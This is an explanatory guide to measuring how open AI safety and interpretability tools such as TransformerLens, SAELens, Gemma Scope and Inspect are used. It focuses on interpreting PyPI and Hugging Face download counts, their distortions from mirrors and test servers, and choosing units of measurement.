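# Measuring the use of open AI safety and interpretability tools

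## What the tools are and what counts as use

An open safety tool is software, trained weights or data released for others to use to make AI systems safer or to understand them. AI companies, government institutes, universities and volunteers publish these tools, mostly free of charge, on the code host GitHub, the Python package index PyPI and the model and dataset host Hugging Face. Measuring their use means finding out who runs them, for what purpose and with what result. This problem is older than AI safety, and much of the method comes from the study of scientific software.

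Use is hard to measure when a tool is free. *Understanding the scientific software ecosystem and its impact* (Howison, Deelman and colleagues, 2015) notes that a company selling software learns who its customers are, and that people seldom leave software unused after paying for it, whereas a free download doesn't show who the user is or whether they ever run the program. Makers of free tools therefore rely on proxies, which are easily counted quantities that stand in for use. *Measuring and Assessing Open Source Project Impact and Community Health*, a guide from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's programme for open scientific software (CZI EOSS), lists eight proxies, including package downloads, citations and GitHub stars (users' public bookmarks of a project). The guide describes them as rough, and popular largely because they are easy to extract.

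### Four kinds of tool

An interpretability library is code for looking inside a model while it runs. TransformerLens, a widely known example, loads a language model, records the numbers that pass between its layers, and lets a researcher alter them and see how the output changes. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library covers 48 model architectures and 9,000 models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to interpret. Training them takes a lot of computing power, so some laboratories release sets they have already trained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, released more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models.

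An evaluation framework runs tests on a model and records the scores. The UK AI Security Institute develops one such framework, *Inspect*, with Meridian Labs. Each Inspect test combines a dataset of questions and target answers, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. One example asks how to store passwords securely, and a second model judges whether the reply matches the target answer, a strong hashing algorithm with salt. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Related toolkits are used to attack and defend machine-learning models, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) counts 28 of them released between 2016 and 2025.

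A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts meant to draw harmful or unwanted behaviour from a model. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, includes about 500 harmful requests. A tester sends them to a model and counts how many it complies with.

The kinds overlap in practice. SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, can fetch a Gemma Scope SAE and attach it to a model through code that extends TransformerLens, so a single experiment may add to the usage figures of all three tools. It also isn't always clear what counts as one tool. Gemma Scope can be counted as one release, as 400 SAEs, or as more than 2,000 if each variant counts separately.

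### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model of its family, that list has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond in contexts that have nothing to do with one another, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains. An SAE translates the list into a much longer one, with about 16,000 entries in the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and about a million in the widest, of which only a few are non-zero for a given token. It then tries to rebuild the original from those few:

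$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f(x)$ the long and mostly empty list of features, and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ switches weak features off; in Gemma Scope every feature has its own learned threshold. Training looks for the weights $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

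The squared distance is the reconstruction error, $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active feature. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features to sort through but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Google DeepMind published several settings for each place in the model.

A researcher who uses a released SAE doesn't have to train one. Following SAELens' *Usage Guide*, they load the SAE with one command, run a sentence such as "The capital of France is" through the model, and list the ten features most active at the last word. They can then look for other texts that activate one of those features and guess what it represents. To test the guess, they set the feature to zero, run the model again and see whether the output changes as expected. An SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so plugging one in makes the model's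 predictions somewhat worse, but SAELens has an option that adds the reconstruction error back. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality, which matters to anyone who wants to treat heavy use of a set of SAEs as evidence that it is good.

### Six levels of use

Researchers who study how research reaches practice have long treated use as a series of stages. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked 1,229 Canadian social scientists what had become of their work over five years. They counted a stage as passed if the scholar said it happened at least "sometimes". By that measure, 868 had passed results on to practitioners, 800 thought the practitioners had read and understood them, and 630 had seen their work cited in practitioners' reports. Fewer reported efforts to adopt the results (534), influence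 on decisions (460) or practical application (412). The scholars were reporting on their own success, and the rates don't carry over to software, but a study of software tools can also ask about each stage separately and can expect the numbers to fall from one stage to the next.

For open safety tools, six levels are enough.

| Level | What happens | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Someone learns that the tool exists | Stars, page views, passing citations |
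| 2. Obtain | Someone gets a copy | Package, model and dataset downloads |
| 3. Run | Someone operates the tool and gets output | Methods sections, saved logs, support questions, usage reports sent by the software |
| 4. Build on | Someone makes new software, data or research that depends on it | Dependents (packages or repositories that declare the tool as a requirement), code contributions, follow-up papers |
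| 5. Decide | A result from the tool affects a choice about an AI system | System cards (developers' published safety reports on their models), other published safety decisions, interviews with the people who chose |
| 6. Outcome | Something goes better than it would have without the tool | Comparison with a credible account of what would have happened otherwise |

Use, in the strict sense, begins at running. Noticing and obtaining come before it, and a better outcome is an effect of it.

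The attention a tool attracts is a poor guide to what people later do with it. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) followed 15 frameworks for building AI agents. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in one month of 2023, but over its life it has drawn only about 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for its rival LangChain. Counting contributors understates use, because most users of any program never contribute code, but that does not easily explain the gap between two projects of the same type.

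Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can overcount it, since a person may try a tool once and drop it, or a bot may download it without anyone intending to run it. They can also undercount use. For example, Gemma Scope has an interactive demonstration on the website Neuronpedia, where visitors can examine features without downloading anything.

Citations are hard to classify as use, because a paper may cite a tool it ran, extended or only mentions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes Gemma Scope 2 in a background passage that could also appear in a paper that never loaded an SAE, so only the methods and results can show whether the tool was used. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a tool wasn't used. The Carpentries' *Rewarding Software Sharing by Mapping Scientific Software* (2015) reports a check of ten papers by researchers who all used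 FFTW, a common mathematical library, and only one paper mentioned it. Howison and colleagues interviewed a developer who laughed about reporting citations to funders, believing that they represented less than a tenth of the scientists who used the software.

Organisations that run a tool use it to different degrees. Education researchers in the 1970s distinguished eight "levels of use" for a new teaching method or technology, and the University of North Texas' *Concerns-based Adoption Model-Levels of Use (CBAM-LoU)* still separates mechanical use from routine use and from later refinement. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. A count of organisations that had run Inspect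 would have included Apollo in the first week of the trial, when it might still have decided against adopting the tool.

Apollo's switch is strong evidence of building, but it doesn't show whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of a score that Inspect recorded. Even a test result that a developer cites may have had no influence, since Landry and colleagues also describe "symbolic" use, in which decision-makers cite research to justify views they already hold. The switch is even weaker evidence about outcomes. Apollo had a working framework before Inspect and would presumably have kept testing models with it. The gain it reported was "features which would take us months to build ourselves", chiefly secure sandboxes for agents and interpretability tooling. Those features are a real benefit, but a much smaller one than making Apollo's evaluations possible would have been.

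The levels describe what happens to a tool, and no one person has to go through them all. A safety team can act on an outside tester's report without installing anything, and a result can affect a decision even if nobody has built further software on the tool that produced it. Each level needs its own evidence. In the Canadian survey, scholars who put more effort into dissemination were more likely to get their results to practitioners and to see them cited, but the effort made no detectable difference to whether the results influenced decisions. A campaign could easily double a tool's downloads without increasing its influence on decisions.

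### Choosing what to count

Counting a tool's users requires a definition of "user". Suppose three organisations use an interpretability library over one year. At university A, two people work with it, and their test server reinstalls it ten times a day. At university B, five people install it twice each. The third organisation is a company that publishes nothing and downloads the library once to an internal server, from which 30 staff in two research teams run it.

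| | Installations from the public index | People | Research groups | Organisations | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 3,652 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Company | 1 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3,663 | 37 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The library has 3,663 installations and is used by three organisations. University A accounts for more than 99 per cent of the installations but only about 5 per cent of the users. The company has four-fifths of the users but would not appear in a count of papers. If university A set its server to keep a stored copy of the library, the installation count would fall sharply even though nobody had stopped using it.

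The right unit depends on what the count is for. Counting people is useful for planning user support. Counting organisations is better for tracking the spread of an evaluation framework, because a laboratory usually chooses one for all its staff. Counting research groups suits SAEs, because one member often does the technical work for several co-authors. None of these counts measures a tool's importance. CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of open-source health, warns in its *Practitioner Guide* that software with a handful of users may be indispensable to a niche field, while a popular package may be a minor and easily replaced part of its users' work. This warning applies especially to safety tools, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

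### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Maintainers decide which features to support and which to drop, often knowing little about who depends on them. The SAELens maintainers write in notes on a redesign that they expect most users to load existing SAEs rather than train new ones. Larson left several loading options out of the new TransformerLens system, including one for spreading a model across several processors, and asked anyone who relied on them to get in touch. He also announced an open-ended user survey. The request and the survey gather information only from people willing to respond. Maintainers need evidence of running and building for each feature and version.

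Laboratories ask about use both when they adopt tools and when they publish them. Before adopting a tool, a laboratory wants to know who else relies on it, who will help when it breaks and whether it will exist next year. Howison and colleagues heard the same questions from working scientists. A laboratory that publishes tools has to decide whether the next release is worth the resources. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of stored activations.

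Funders decide whether to start, renew or end support for a tool. They care most about decisions and outcomes, but evidence on these is the scarcest, and grant applicants mostly offer download and citation counts.

### Writing a testable question

Software engineers have a scheme for choosing measures, which the University of Maryland's *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm* sets out. Before picking any number, the investigator states what they are studying, which characteristic of it matters, who needs the information and how that person will use the result. Applied to an open safety tool, the scheme leads to a question that names the tool, the user group, the level of use and the period, with the unit of counting built in:

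*Between [start] and [end], how many [units] in [user group] [noticed, obtained, ran, built on, or made a decision using] [tool and version]?*

One way to measure the use of Gemma Scope is to ask, "Between January and December 2025, how many research groups outside Google published a paper that reports results from running a Gemma Scope SAE?" One person can search for those papers, and another can check the count. Naming the version keeps a move to Gemma Scope 2 from being mistaken for a loss of interest in SAEs. "Is Gemma Scope widely used?" is too vague, since almost any finding could support a yes.

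Larson, the maintainer of TransformerLens, intends to remove HookedTransformer, the library's older way of loading models, in the next major version. It would help him to know how many actively maintained public repositories contained code that still called HookedTransformer six months after the April 2026 release. A funder of Inspect might want to know whether any company that published a system card in the second half of 2026 gave a result obtained with Inspect as a reason for restricting or delaying a model.

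The investigator should settle borderline cases before looking at the data. For the Gemma Scope question, these include whether a paper counts if its authors only browsed features on Neuronpedia, and whether two papers from one group count as one. It also helps to write down in advance what number would change the decision. If a laboratory would train the next set of SAEs whether it found five groups or fifty, it doesn't need to do the search.

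## Reading Python package downloads

PyPI publishes a record of every package download, so downloads are the easiest proxy to get for the use of tools such as Inspect, SAELens and TransformerLens, though they don't show whether anyone ran the tool after downloading it.

PyPI stopped showing download counts on its own pages in 2013. According to the announcement, *PyPI Download Counts*, the counts were inaccurate, hard to produce on PyPI's new delivery network and not very useful, since a project with many downloads isn't necessarily good. Some researchers still avoid download counts. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), for example, takes its baseline for a package's importance from the dependency network instead.

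### From the install command to the log

One `pip install` command can cause dozens of downloads or none. When a researcher runs `pip install sae-lens`, the installer, pip, looks up SAELens on PyPI and reads which other packages it needs. DepScope's *sae-lens* page lists 14 of these dependencies, including TransformerLens, and most of them have dependencies of their own. pip chooses a compatible set of versions, skips any that are already installed, and downloads only the files it can't find in a cache on the researcher's disk.

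With each request, pip sends a line of text containing its name and version, the Python version, the operating system, and a guess at whether the computer is a test server. Docs.rs' *uv-client 0.0.5* shows that uv, a newer installer, sends the same kinds of information. PyPI's delivery network logs the requests, and a program described in PyPI's *linehaul 1.0.3* parses the logs and copies them to a public table on BigQuery, Google's service for querying large datasets. The table has one row per downloaded file, with the time, project, version, country and installer. The rows don't identify people, so a thousand rows could come from a thousand people or from one script.

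In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) showed how easily a script can add to PyPI's download log. In June 2023, they used a script to download each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, with pip's cache switched off so that every download reached PyPI. By the end, the median package in this group had 83 more downloads than the median package they had left alone. Later downloads showed no detectable rise, so the added downloads did not appear to attract real developers.

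### What raises and lowers the count

A mirror is a copy of PyPI that an organisation keeps for speed or security. Its software, often bandersnatch, downloads every new file of every package. This causes a jump in downloads whenever a package has a new release, according to the *FAQs* of PyPI Stats, a statistics site run by the Python Software Foundation. People who install from the mirror don't appear in PyPI's log. Mirrors therefore tend to inflate the counts of obscure packages and hide some users of popular ones. Bots that download the entire index for analysis also add to the counts, according to *SpellBound* (2020).

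Mirrors account for a smaller share of PyPI downloads than they once did. In 2013, one known mirroring script accounted for about a quarter of downloads. hugovk.dev's *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data* examined a more recent day, when the mirroring tool bandersnatch accounted for 6.2 million of 1.31 billion downloads, or less than 0.5%. But mirrors download every package, however few people use it, so they can still make up much of the count for a package with few users.

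Test servers are a much larger source. Software teams use them to reinstall a project and its dependencies after each change to the code, a practice known as continuous integration (CI). In one week of data from *PyPI Download stats, past 7 days* (miketheman, 2024), installers reported a test server for about 31 per cent of downloads on weekdays and 22 per cent at the weekend. The true share is probably higher, because downloads from a test server that pip fails to recognise look like an ordinary user's. *pre-PEP*, a proposal to standardise what installers report, points out that pip has to rely on indirect clues in its environment to detect these servers.

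A weekday peak is also an unreliable sign of human use. In these figures, flagged test-server downloads fell by 60 per cent at the weekend, while all other downloads fell by only 35 per cent. Test servers presumably follow the working week because developers trigger them by submitting code.

Containers (packaged environments built from a fixed recipe) often start with an empty cache and download their packages again at each rebuild. AI coding agents may do the same in every new workspace. Shen and Sood note that these agents choose and install packages with little human oversight. Mistakes also add downloads. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) describes server scripts that accidentally download one package hundreds or thousands of times.

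Caches and internal company servers lower the count. Many companies run a program such as Artifactory or Nexus, which downloads a package once and passes it on to staff. In the previous section's example, 30 people at a company shared one download. PyPI's log also doesn't include installs through Conda, a separate distribution system.

Analysts disagree about how to treat these company servers. PyPI Stats removes Artifactory as a mirror, while Shen and Sood keep it and classify its downloads as human. A commercial site, also called PyPI Stats, offers a filter that removes both Artifactory and Nexus, according to PyPI Stats' *Guide*. One company download might serve thirty researchers or none, so it is best to report these servers' downloads on a separate line.

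### Querying the log

The following query returns a week of downloads for SAELens, TransformerLens and an obscure package for comparison:

```sql
SELECT
  file.project AS project,
  DATE(timestamp) AS day,
  details.installer.name AS installer,
  details.ci AS test_server,
  file.version AS version,
  country_code,
  COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
WHERE file.project IN ('sae-lens', 'transformer-lens', 'saenews')
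  AND DATE(timestamp) BETWEEN '2026-04-24' AND '2026-04-30'
GROUP BY project, day, installer, test_server, version, country_code
```

With the result in a spreadsheet, the analysis takes six steps.

1. Check the period. It should cover whole weeks, because weekends are quieter. It should also start after 26 July 2018, since a fault before that date made totals too low by a factor of about ten, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*.
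2. Remove the known mirrors (bandersnatch, z3c.pypimirror and devpi) and put Artifactory and Nexus on their own line. Keep the rows with no installer name, which a simple "not in this list" filter in SQL would silently drop.
3. Split the rest by installer and by the test-server flag. Downloads by pip or uv without the flag are the closest thing to human installations, though they still include a lot of automation.
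4. Split by version. Someone who runs a plain install command usually gets the newest version that works on their computer, so heavy traffic to old versions needs another explanation.
5. Split by country and day. The country is where the computer is, so a researcher in Kenya who rents a server in Virginia counts as American.
6. Compare what remains with background traffic, meaning the downloads that a package gets even if hardly anyone uses it.

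Splitting downloads by country and day can help show where they come from and whether they are automated. *Download Statistics*, published by SimBA, a free research tool for analysing animal behaviour, shows 22,208 downloads from 35 countries between 13 October and 12 November 2026. The busiest day, a Sunday, had 3,640 downloads, about five times the daily average. Because the weekend is the quietest part of the week, this burst looks more like automation than a sudden rush of scientists, although the count alone can't prove it.

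Google allows about a terabyte of free queries a month. The hugovk.dev analysis found that a query's price depended on the number of days it covered, and that returning one package cost as much as returning all 531,022. Ibis' *Better PyPI stats with Python* describes a free copy of the data that anyone can query without a Google account. PyPI Stats is even simpler and leaves out known mirrors by default, but it keeps only 180 days of data, so a maintainer who wants a longer history has to save the data regularly.

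### How much traffic is background

Even a package with almost no users gets downloads. pepy.tech shows 205 downloads in 30 days for *explainable-transformers*, which has a single version, and 793 for *saenews*, which has roughly 65. No version of *saenews* had more than 6.5 per cent of the quarter's downloads. One would expect mirrors and bots that copy everything to spread downloads thinly and evenly across many old releases in this way.

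An author can raise a package's download count just by releasing new versions more often. npm, the index for JavaScript packages, has described how dozens of mirrors copy each new release as soon as it appears. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 650 monthly downloads for tiny-dashboard, which had 18 versions and 8 GitHub stars. Dictionary-learning, a library for training sparse autoencoders, had 194 monthly downloads, with 253 stars but only one version.

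A good comparison package is obscure but has about as many releases as the tool in question. Saenews gets about 12 downloads per version per month. At that rate, SAELens, which had 239 versions in spring 2026, would get about 2,900 background downloads a month, or 700 a week, roughly 4 per cent of its actual count. The real share is probably higher, because SAELens releases new versions often and mirrors fetch each one. Even so, this kind of background traffic falls far short of explaining SAELens's downloads, though it could explain nearly all the downloads of a package that gets 200 a month.

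### Inspect's 115 million downloads

pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page, as it stood in September 2026, gave Inspect 115,513,499 downloads in all and 3,685,829 in the last 30 days. Both figures include test servers. The page also showed a "selected total" of 48.14 million beside a chart of the last 90 days, and it would be easy to take that for the quarter's downloads. The real figure is about half as large.

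The chart has one line for all versions and another for versions whose number begins with 0. Every version of Inspect begins with 0, so the selected total counts each download twice. Figures for other packages confirm this. Explainable-transformers had 555 downloads in its quarter and a selected total of 1,110. On pepy.tech, the newer package *trainlens* has a selected total of 37,250 but only 21,392 downloads since it first appeared. Without double counting, the selected total could not be higher than the number of downloads since the package appeared.

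About 24 million is a safe estimate of Inspect's downloads. Half of its selected total is 24.07 million, and the rows of the page's version table add up to 23.8 million. The top version in that table, 0.3.207, had 1.5 million downloads, or 6.2 per cent, which implies about 24.2 million in all.

| Period | Downloads | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| One week in summer 2026 | 3,331,298 | 476,000 |
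| First 60 days of the quarter | about 20 million | about 340,000 |
| Last 30 days of the quarter | 3,685,829 | 123,000 |
| Last day | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The summer figure comes from DepScope's *inspect-ai* page and is nearly as large as the later 30-day total. The last day fell on a weekend, which exaggerates the drop. Even so, the daily average in the last 30 days was little more than a third of the average for the previous 60.

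It is very unlikely that nearly two-thirds of Inspect's users stopped using it within weeks. A few sources that download heavily could produce a change this size on their own. A thousand containers that each reinstalled Inspect every three minutes would make 480,000 downloads a day, slightly more than the summer average, but these totals don't show whether containers were responsible. Maintainers of another package asked about a similar spike in *Package in PyPI suddenly getting huge increase in downloads?*, a thread on the Python forum. The replies offered only guesses, such as a company rolling out an app or someone starting up a computing cluster.

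Installing inspect-evals, Inspect's companion package of ready-made tests, also installs Inspect, but this can account for only a small part of Inspect's downloads. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* page lists 455,800 monthly downloads for inspect-evals, about an eighth of Inspect's September figure.

The version table is more informative. The eight versions it names account for only a fifth of the quarter's 24 million downloads. None of the others can have had more than 293,700 downloads, the figure for the last version named, so the remaining 18.9 million must be spread across at least 65 versions. CERN's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) page dates the recent releases, and together with the pepy.tech page it shows that about 46 versions of Inspect came out between 23 May and 26 September. Even if each of those had 293,700 downloads, more than 9 million of the quarter's downloads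 would still have gone to versions from 23 May or earlier.

New users typing a plain install command wouldn't normally produce that pattern. It could come from projects that require an exact version of Inspect, or from programs that copy old releases in bulk. Splitting the downloads by installer and test-server flag would help distinguish these causes. Inspect may well have thousands of users, but its 115 million downloads are no basis for estimating how many.

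### SAELens and TransformerLens

SAELens had 18,241 downloads in the week before 1 May 2026. TransformerLens had 19,350 in almost the same week, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens* page, and 19,775 two weeks earlier, according to DepScope's *transformer_lens* page. Installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, so many of the TransformerLens downloads may come from people who wanted SAELens, and the similar counts may not mean that the two libraries are equally popular.

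If every SAELens download had led to a TransformerLens download, SAELens would account for 94 per cent of the TransformerLens count and only 1,109 downloads would remain. It is tempting to report that remainder as the number of people who chose TransformerLens for itself. The subtraction works only if no computer already had a copy of TransformerLens. More generally, if $S$ and $T$ are the weekly downloads of SAELens and TransformerLens, and $f$ is the fraction of SAELens downloads that also fetched TransformerLens from PyPI, the remainder is

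$$R = T - fS$$

With $f=1$ this gives 1,109, with $f=0.5$ about 10,200, and with $f=0$ the full 19,350. The public log doesn't link the downloads that belong to one installation, so it can't be used to find $f$.

$f$ is probably well below 1. SAELens had published 239 versions by then and TransformerLens 63, so someone who upgrades SAELens will often already have a compatible version of TransformerLens, and pip won't download it again. Mirrors also copy each SAELens release without installing its dependencies.

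Even with a correct $f$, the remainder would not be the number of people who chose TransformerLens. A developer who tests SAELens from its source code downloads TransformerLens from PyPI but not SAELens, and other packages install TransformerLens too. We can say only that SAELens downloads could account for anything from almost none to 94 per cent of TransformerLens downloads in that week. It is better to keep the two counts separate, because adding them could count up to 18,241 installations twice.

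Daily figures could narrow the range. If most TransformerLens downloads come from SAELens installations, a burst of those installations should appear in both series on the same day, and the ratio between the two should be similar across countries and installers. Mirror downloads need to be excluded first, because mirrors download each library when it publishes a release. A better test would be possible if a future SAELens version stopped requiring TransformerLens, since the resulting fall in TransformerLens downloads would indicate how many had come through SAELens.

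### What versions can reveal

Transformers-interpret is a library for explaining the predictions of language models. Its pepy.tech page shows about 41,700 downloads in a quarter, 92.9 per cent of them for version 0.10.0. No version other than 0.10.0 and 0.5.2 had more than 123 downloads.

Those neglected versions provide a baseline for automated downloads of the package. Mirrors and bots that copy everything should fetch version 0.10.0 about as often as its neighbours, but it had 38,700 downloads, more than 300 times as many as any of the neglected versions, so something was installing it deliberately. Version 0.5.2 also stands out, with about 1,500 downloads, perhaps because an old project or tutorial still specifies that release.

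Downloads may be concentrated in version 0.10.0 because it is the newest version, which people get when they install the library without naming a version, or because one automated job keeps reinstalling it. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but downloads fell to 4,498 in the last 30 days, about a quarter of the monthly rate in the first two months of the quarter. A steady group of individual users wouldn't normally produce such a drop.

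The download page gives no release date, so finding out whether anyone still maintains the library requires checking its release history and recent code changes. Even a long period without updates wouldn't prove that people had stopped using it, because old tools often stay in working projects for years. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* discusses this kind of persistence using the example of the affy package, which was written for a gene-measurement technology that newer methods have largely replaced.

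Version counts are also useful to maintainers who plan to remove a feature. Larson could compare downloads of TransformerLens 2 and 3 before dropping the older way of loading models. A large share for version 2 would suggest that many projects haven't moved, though one busy test server could also produce it. Version 3 still includes the older loading method, so its downloads don't show that people have stopped using that method.

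### Measuring a trend

Download counts are a better measure of change over time than of the number of users. SAELens had 2,577 downloads a month in mid-2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page, and 16,800 a month in 2025. The DepScope figure for spring 2026 is 18,241 a week, or about 78,000 a month. Downloads therefore rose roughly thirtyfold in two years, far more than background traffic could explain.

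The rise still doesn't mean that SAELens has thirty times as many users. Frequent releases lead to more downloads by mirrors, and every project that adds SAELens to its automatic tests can contribute downloads daily. The figures also come from two different services, which may filter the log differently. A stronger analysis would take all three dates from the public log and apply the same filters to each. It would use the median day in each period, so that a burst like SimBA's Sunday peak has little influence. It would also check whether the rise appears in several countries and with both pip and uv, because growth from a single country and installer could come from one organisation.

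After those checks, a maintainer could defend a sentence such as: "Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, median daily downloads of SAELens, excluding known mirrors and flagged test servers, rose by a factor of four." The factor is only an illustration. Because the sentence gives the period, the unit and the filters, another person can repeat the query and get the same answer.

If a tool's filtered downloads stay as low as those of an obscure package with a similar number of releases, few people are probably getting it directly from PyPI. Before concluding that nobody uses it, an investigator should check Conda and ask any large organisation known to have adopted the tool whether it installs from an internal copy.

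## Reading model and dataset downloads on Hugging Face

Most trained SAEs and red-teaming datasets are on Hugging Face rather than PyPI. Hugging Face classes an SAE as a model, and it shows a download count on most model and dataset pages. It doesn't publish the log behind those counts, so outsiders can't filter out downloads by test servers as they can with PyPI. To interpret the totals, they need to know what counts as a download, and the rules differ for models and datasets.

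### Two counting rules

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, which may hold several weight files or the same weights in several formats. To avoid counting one download many times, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The usual query file is config.json, a small settings file. Every request for it counts as a download, even a HEAD request, which fetches only information about the file, such as its size. A program can therefore add to the count just by checking whether its stored copy is up to date.

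Software libraries can replace the default with their own query files. For example, the nemo library counts every file ending in .nemo. Hugging Face also counts every file in GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file, so someone who copies a repository with ten GGUF versions of a model adds ten downloads.

For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one IP address fetches within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Before September 2024, it counted calls to `load_dataset`, a command in its Python library for datasets, so it missed files that people saved through the website or with general download tools.

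Suppose people fetch a model and a dataset in exactly the same ways, and each load in Python requests the model's config.json once:

| What happens | Model | Dataset, current rule | Dataset, before September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person loads it in Python ten times in four minutes while fixing a bug | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten students who share an IP address each load it in Python within four minutes | 10 | 1 | 10 |
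| One person saves only the largest file through the website | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A test server loads it in Python every hour for a day | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 44 | 27 | 44 |

Twelve people and one test server produce 44 model downloads but 27 dataset downloads. The five-minute rule removes quick repeats, but it also counts the ten students as one and leaves in the test server's downloads, which make up nearly 90% of the dataset total, so a model with more downloads than a dataset may not have more users.

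The example also shows why a dataset's counts from before and after September 2024 can't be compared. The change of rule alone cuts the count from 44 to 27, but it would have raised the count if most people had used the website. The old count didn't record people who used the website, so no fixed factor can convert one series into the other. For a red-teaming dataset released in 2023, such as AdvBench, it is safest to start the series in October 2024 or plot the two periods separately.

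### Why Gemma Scope has no download count

Google's Gemma Scope is one of the best-known SAE releases, but at least part of it has no public download count. In March 2026, the page for *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, a set of SAEs for the largest Gemma 2 model, had a dash instead of a monthly figure and a notice that downloads were not tracked. The landing page for *Gemma Scope 2* had the same notice.

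The landing page's download count has an innocent explanation. Google's *gemma-scope-2* repository contains two text files and a small technical file, but no weights or config.json, so people who want the SAEs have to go to ten other repositories. The landing page for the original Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues, works the same way and links to nine repositories of weights.

The 27B repository does contain weights, but its layout can explain the missing download count. In October 2024, its top level held a README, a technical file and three folders, one for each layer that Google had covered, but no config.json. Without a query file, Hugging Face counts no downloads, however many people fetch the SAEs inside the folders. The page labels the repository as SAELens, but that label would produce a count only if someone had registered a query file for SAELens.

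It is unclear whether Hugging Face counts downloads of the Gemma Scope 2 weights. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* repository has a config.json file for each SAE, but these files are in subfolders. Hugging Face's published filter for diffusers, a library for image generation, matches a file's full path and deliberately excludes weight files in subfolders. If the default rule works the same way, the config.json files don't count. If it counts them, a researcher who compares 30 SAEs may add 30 downloads. An analyst should open the live page of each of the 19 weight repositories in the two releases and record whether it shows a number, a zero or a notice.

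A publisher can fix a missing count by proposing a change to Hugging Face's open-source code that names the query files for a library. The SAELens maintainers would have to decide what counts as one download. Counting the weight file of every SAE would show how many SAEs people fetch, but a single project that covers every layer would add dozens of downloads. Google could instead put a config.json at the top of each repository, but SAELens may not request that file when it loads a single SAE, so the count could miss most users. It is best to settle this before release because a later change may not count earlier downloads.

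Until then, the count is missing, and missing data should never be recorded as zero. A ranking of SAE releases that did so would put Gemma Scope at the bottom, even though people have used its weights thousands of times through a website, as described below.

### The 30-day and all-time counts

Hugging Face publishes two totals for each tracked model, one for the last 30 days and one for the whole period since the model's release. The 30-day count can fall without any change in current behaviour. If $d_t$ is the number of downloads on day $t$ and $D_t$ is the 30-day count, then

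$$D_t-D_{t-1}=d_t-d_{t-30}$$

If a test server made 3,000 downloads on 1 June and then stopped, the count would drop by 3,000 on 1 July, when 1 June leaves the 30-day window. An analyst who saw only the July figures could mistake the drop for a loss of users.

The all-time total should only rise, so the difference between two daily readings should equal the day's downloads. In June 2026, a developer who had been collecting these readings reported on Hugging Face's forum that some totals were falling (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). The total for Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, fell by 8.6 per cent in five days, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. The totals for two other models fell by 3.6 and 10.4 per cent. Hugging Face staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it, but didn't give a cause. The thread also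 lists earlier faults, including counts stuck at zero, so even a zero on the page needs checking.

Another user advised treating a negative difference as a revision of the count rather than as negative downloads. That is sensible, but the difference is negative only when the revision is larger than the day's new downloads. If a model gains 50,000 downloads on a day when Hugging Face removes 30,000 old ones, the total rises by 20,000 and the revision is hidden. It is safer to save the raw totals with their dates and avoid drawing conclusions from single days.

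### What publishers can see

Organisations on Hugging Face's paid Team and Enterprise plans can export daily download counts for every model and dataset they have published, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. They don't have to record the counts themselves each day, and they can see whether a month's downloads were steady or came in one burst. The daily counts still include repeat downloads by the same user.

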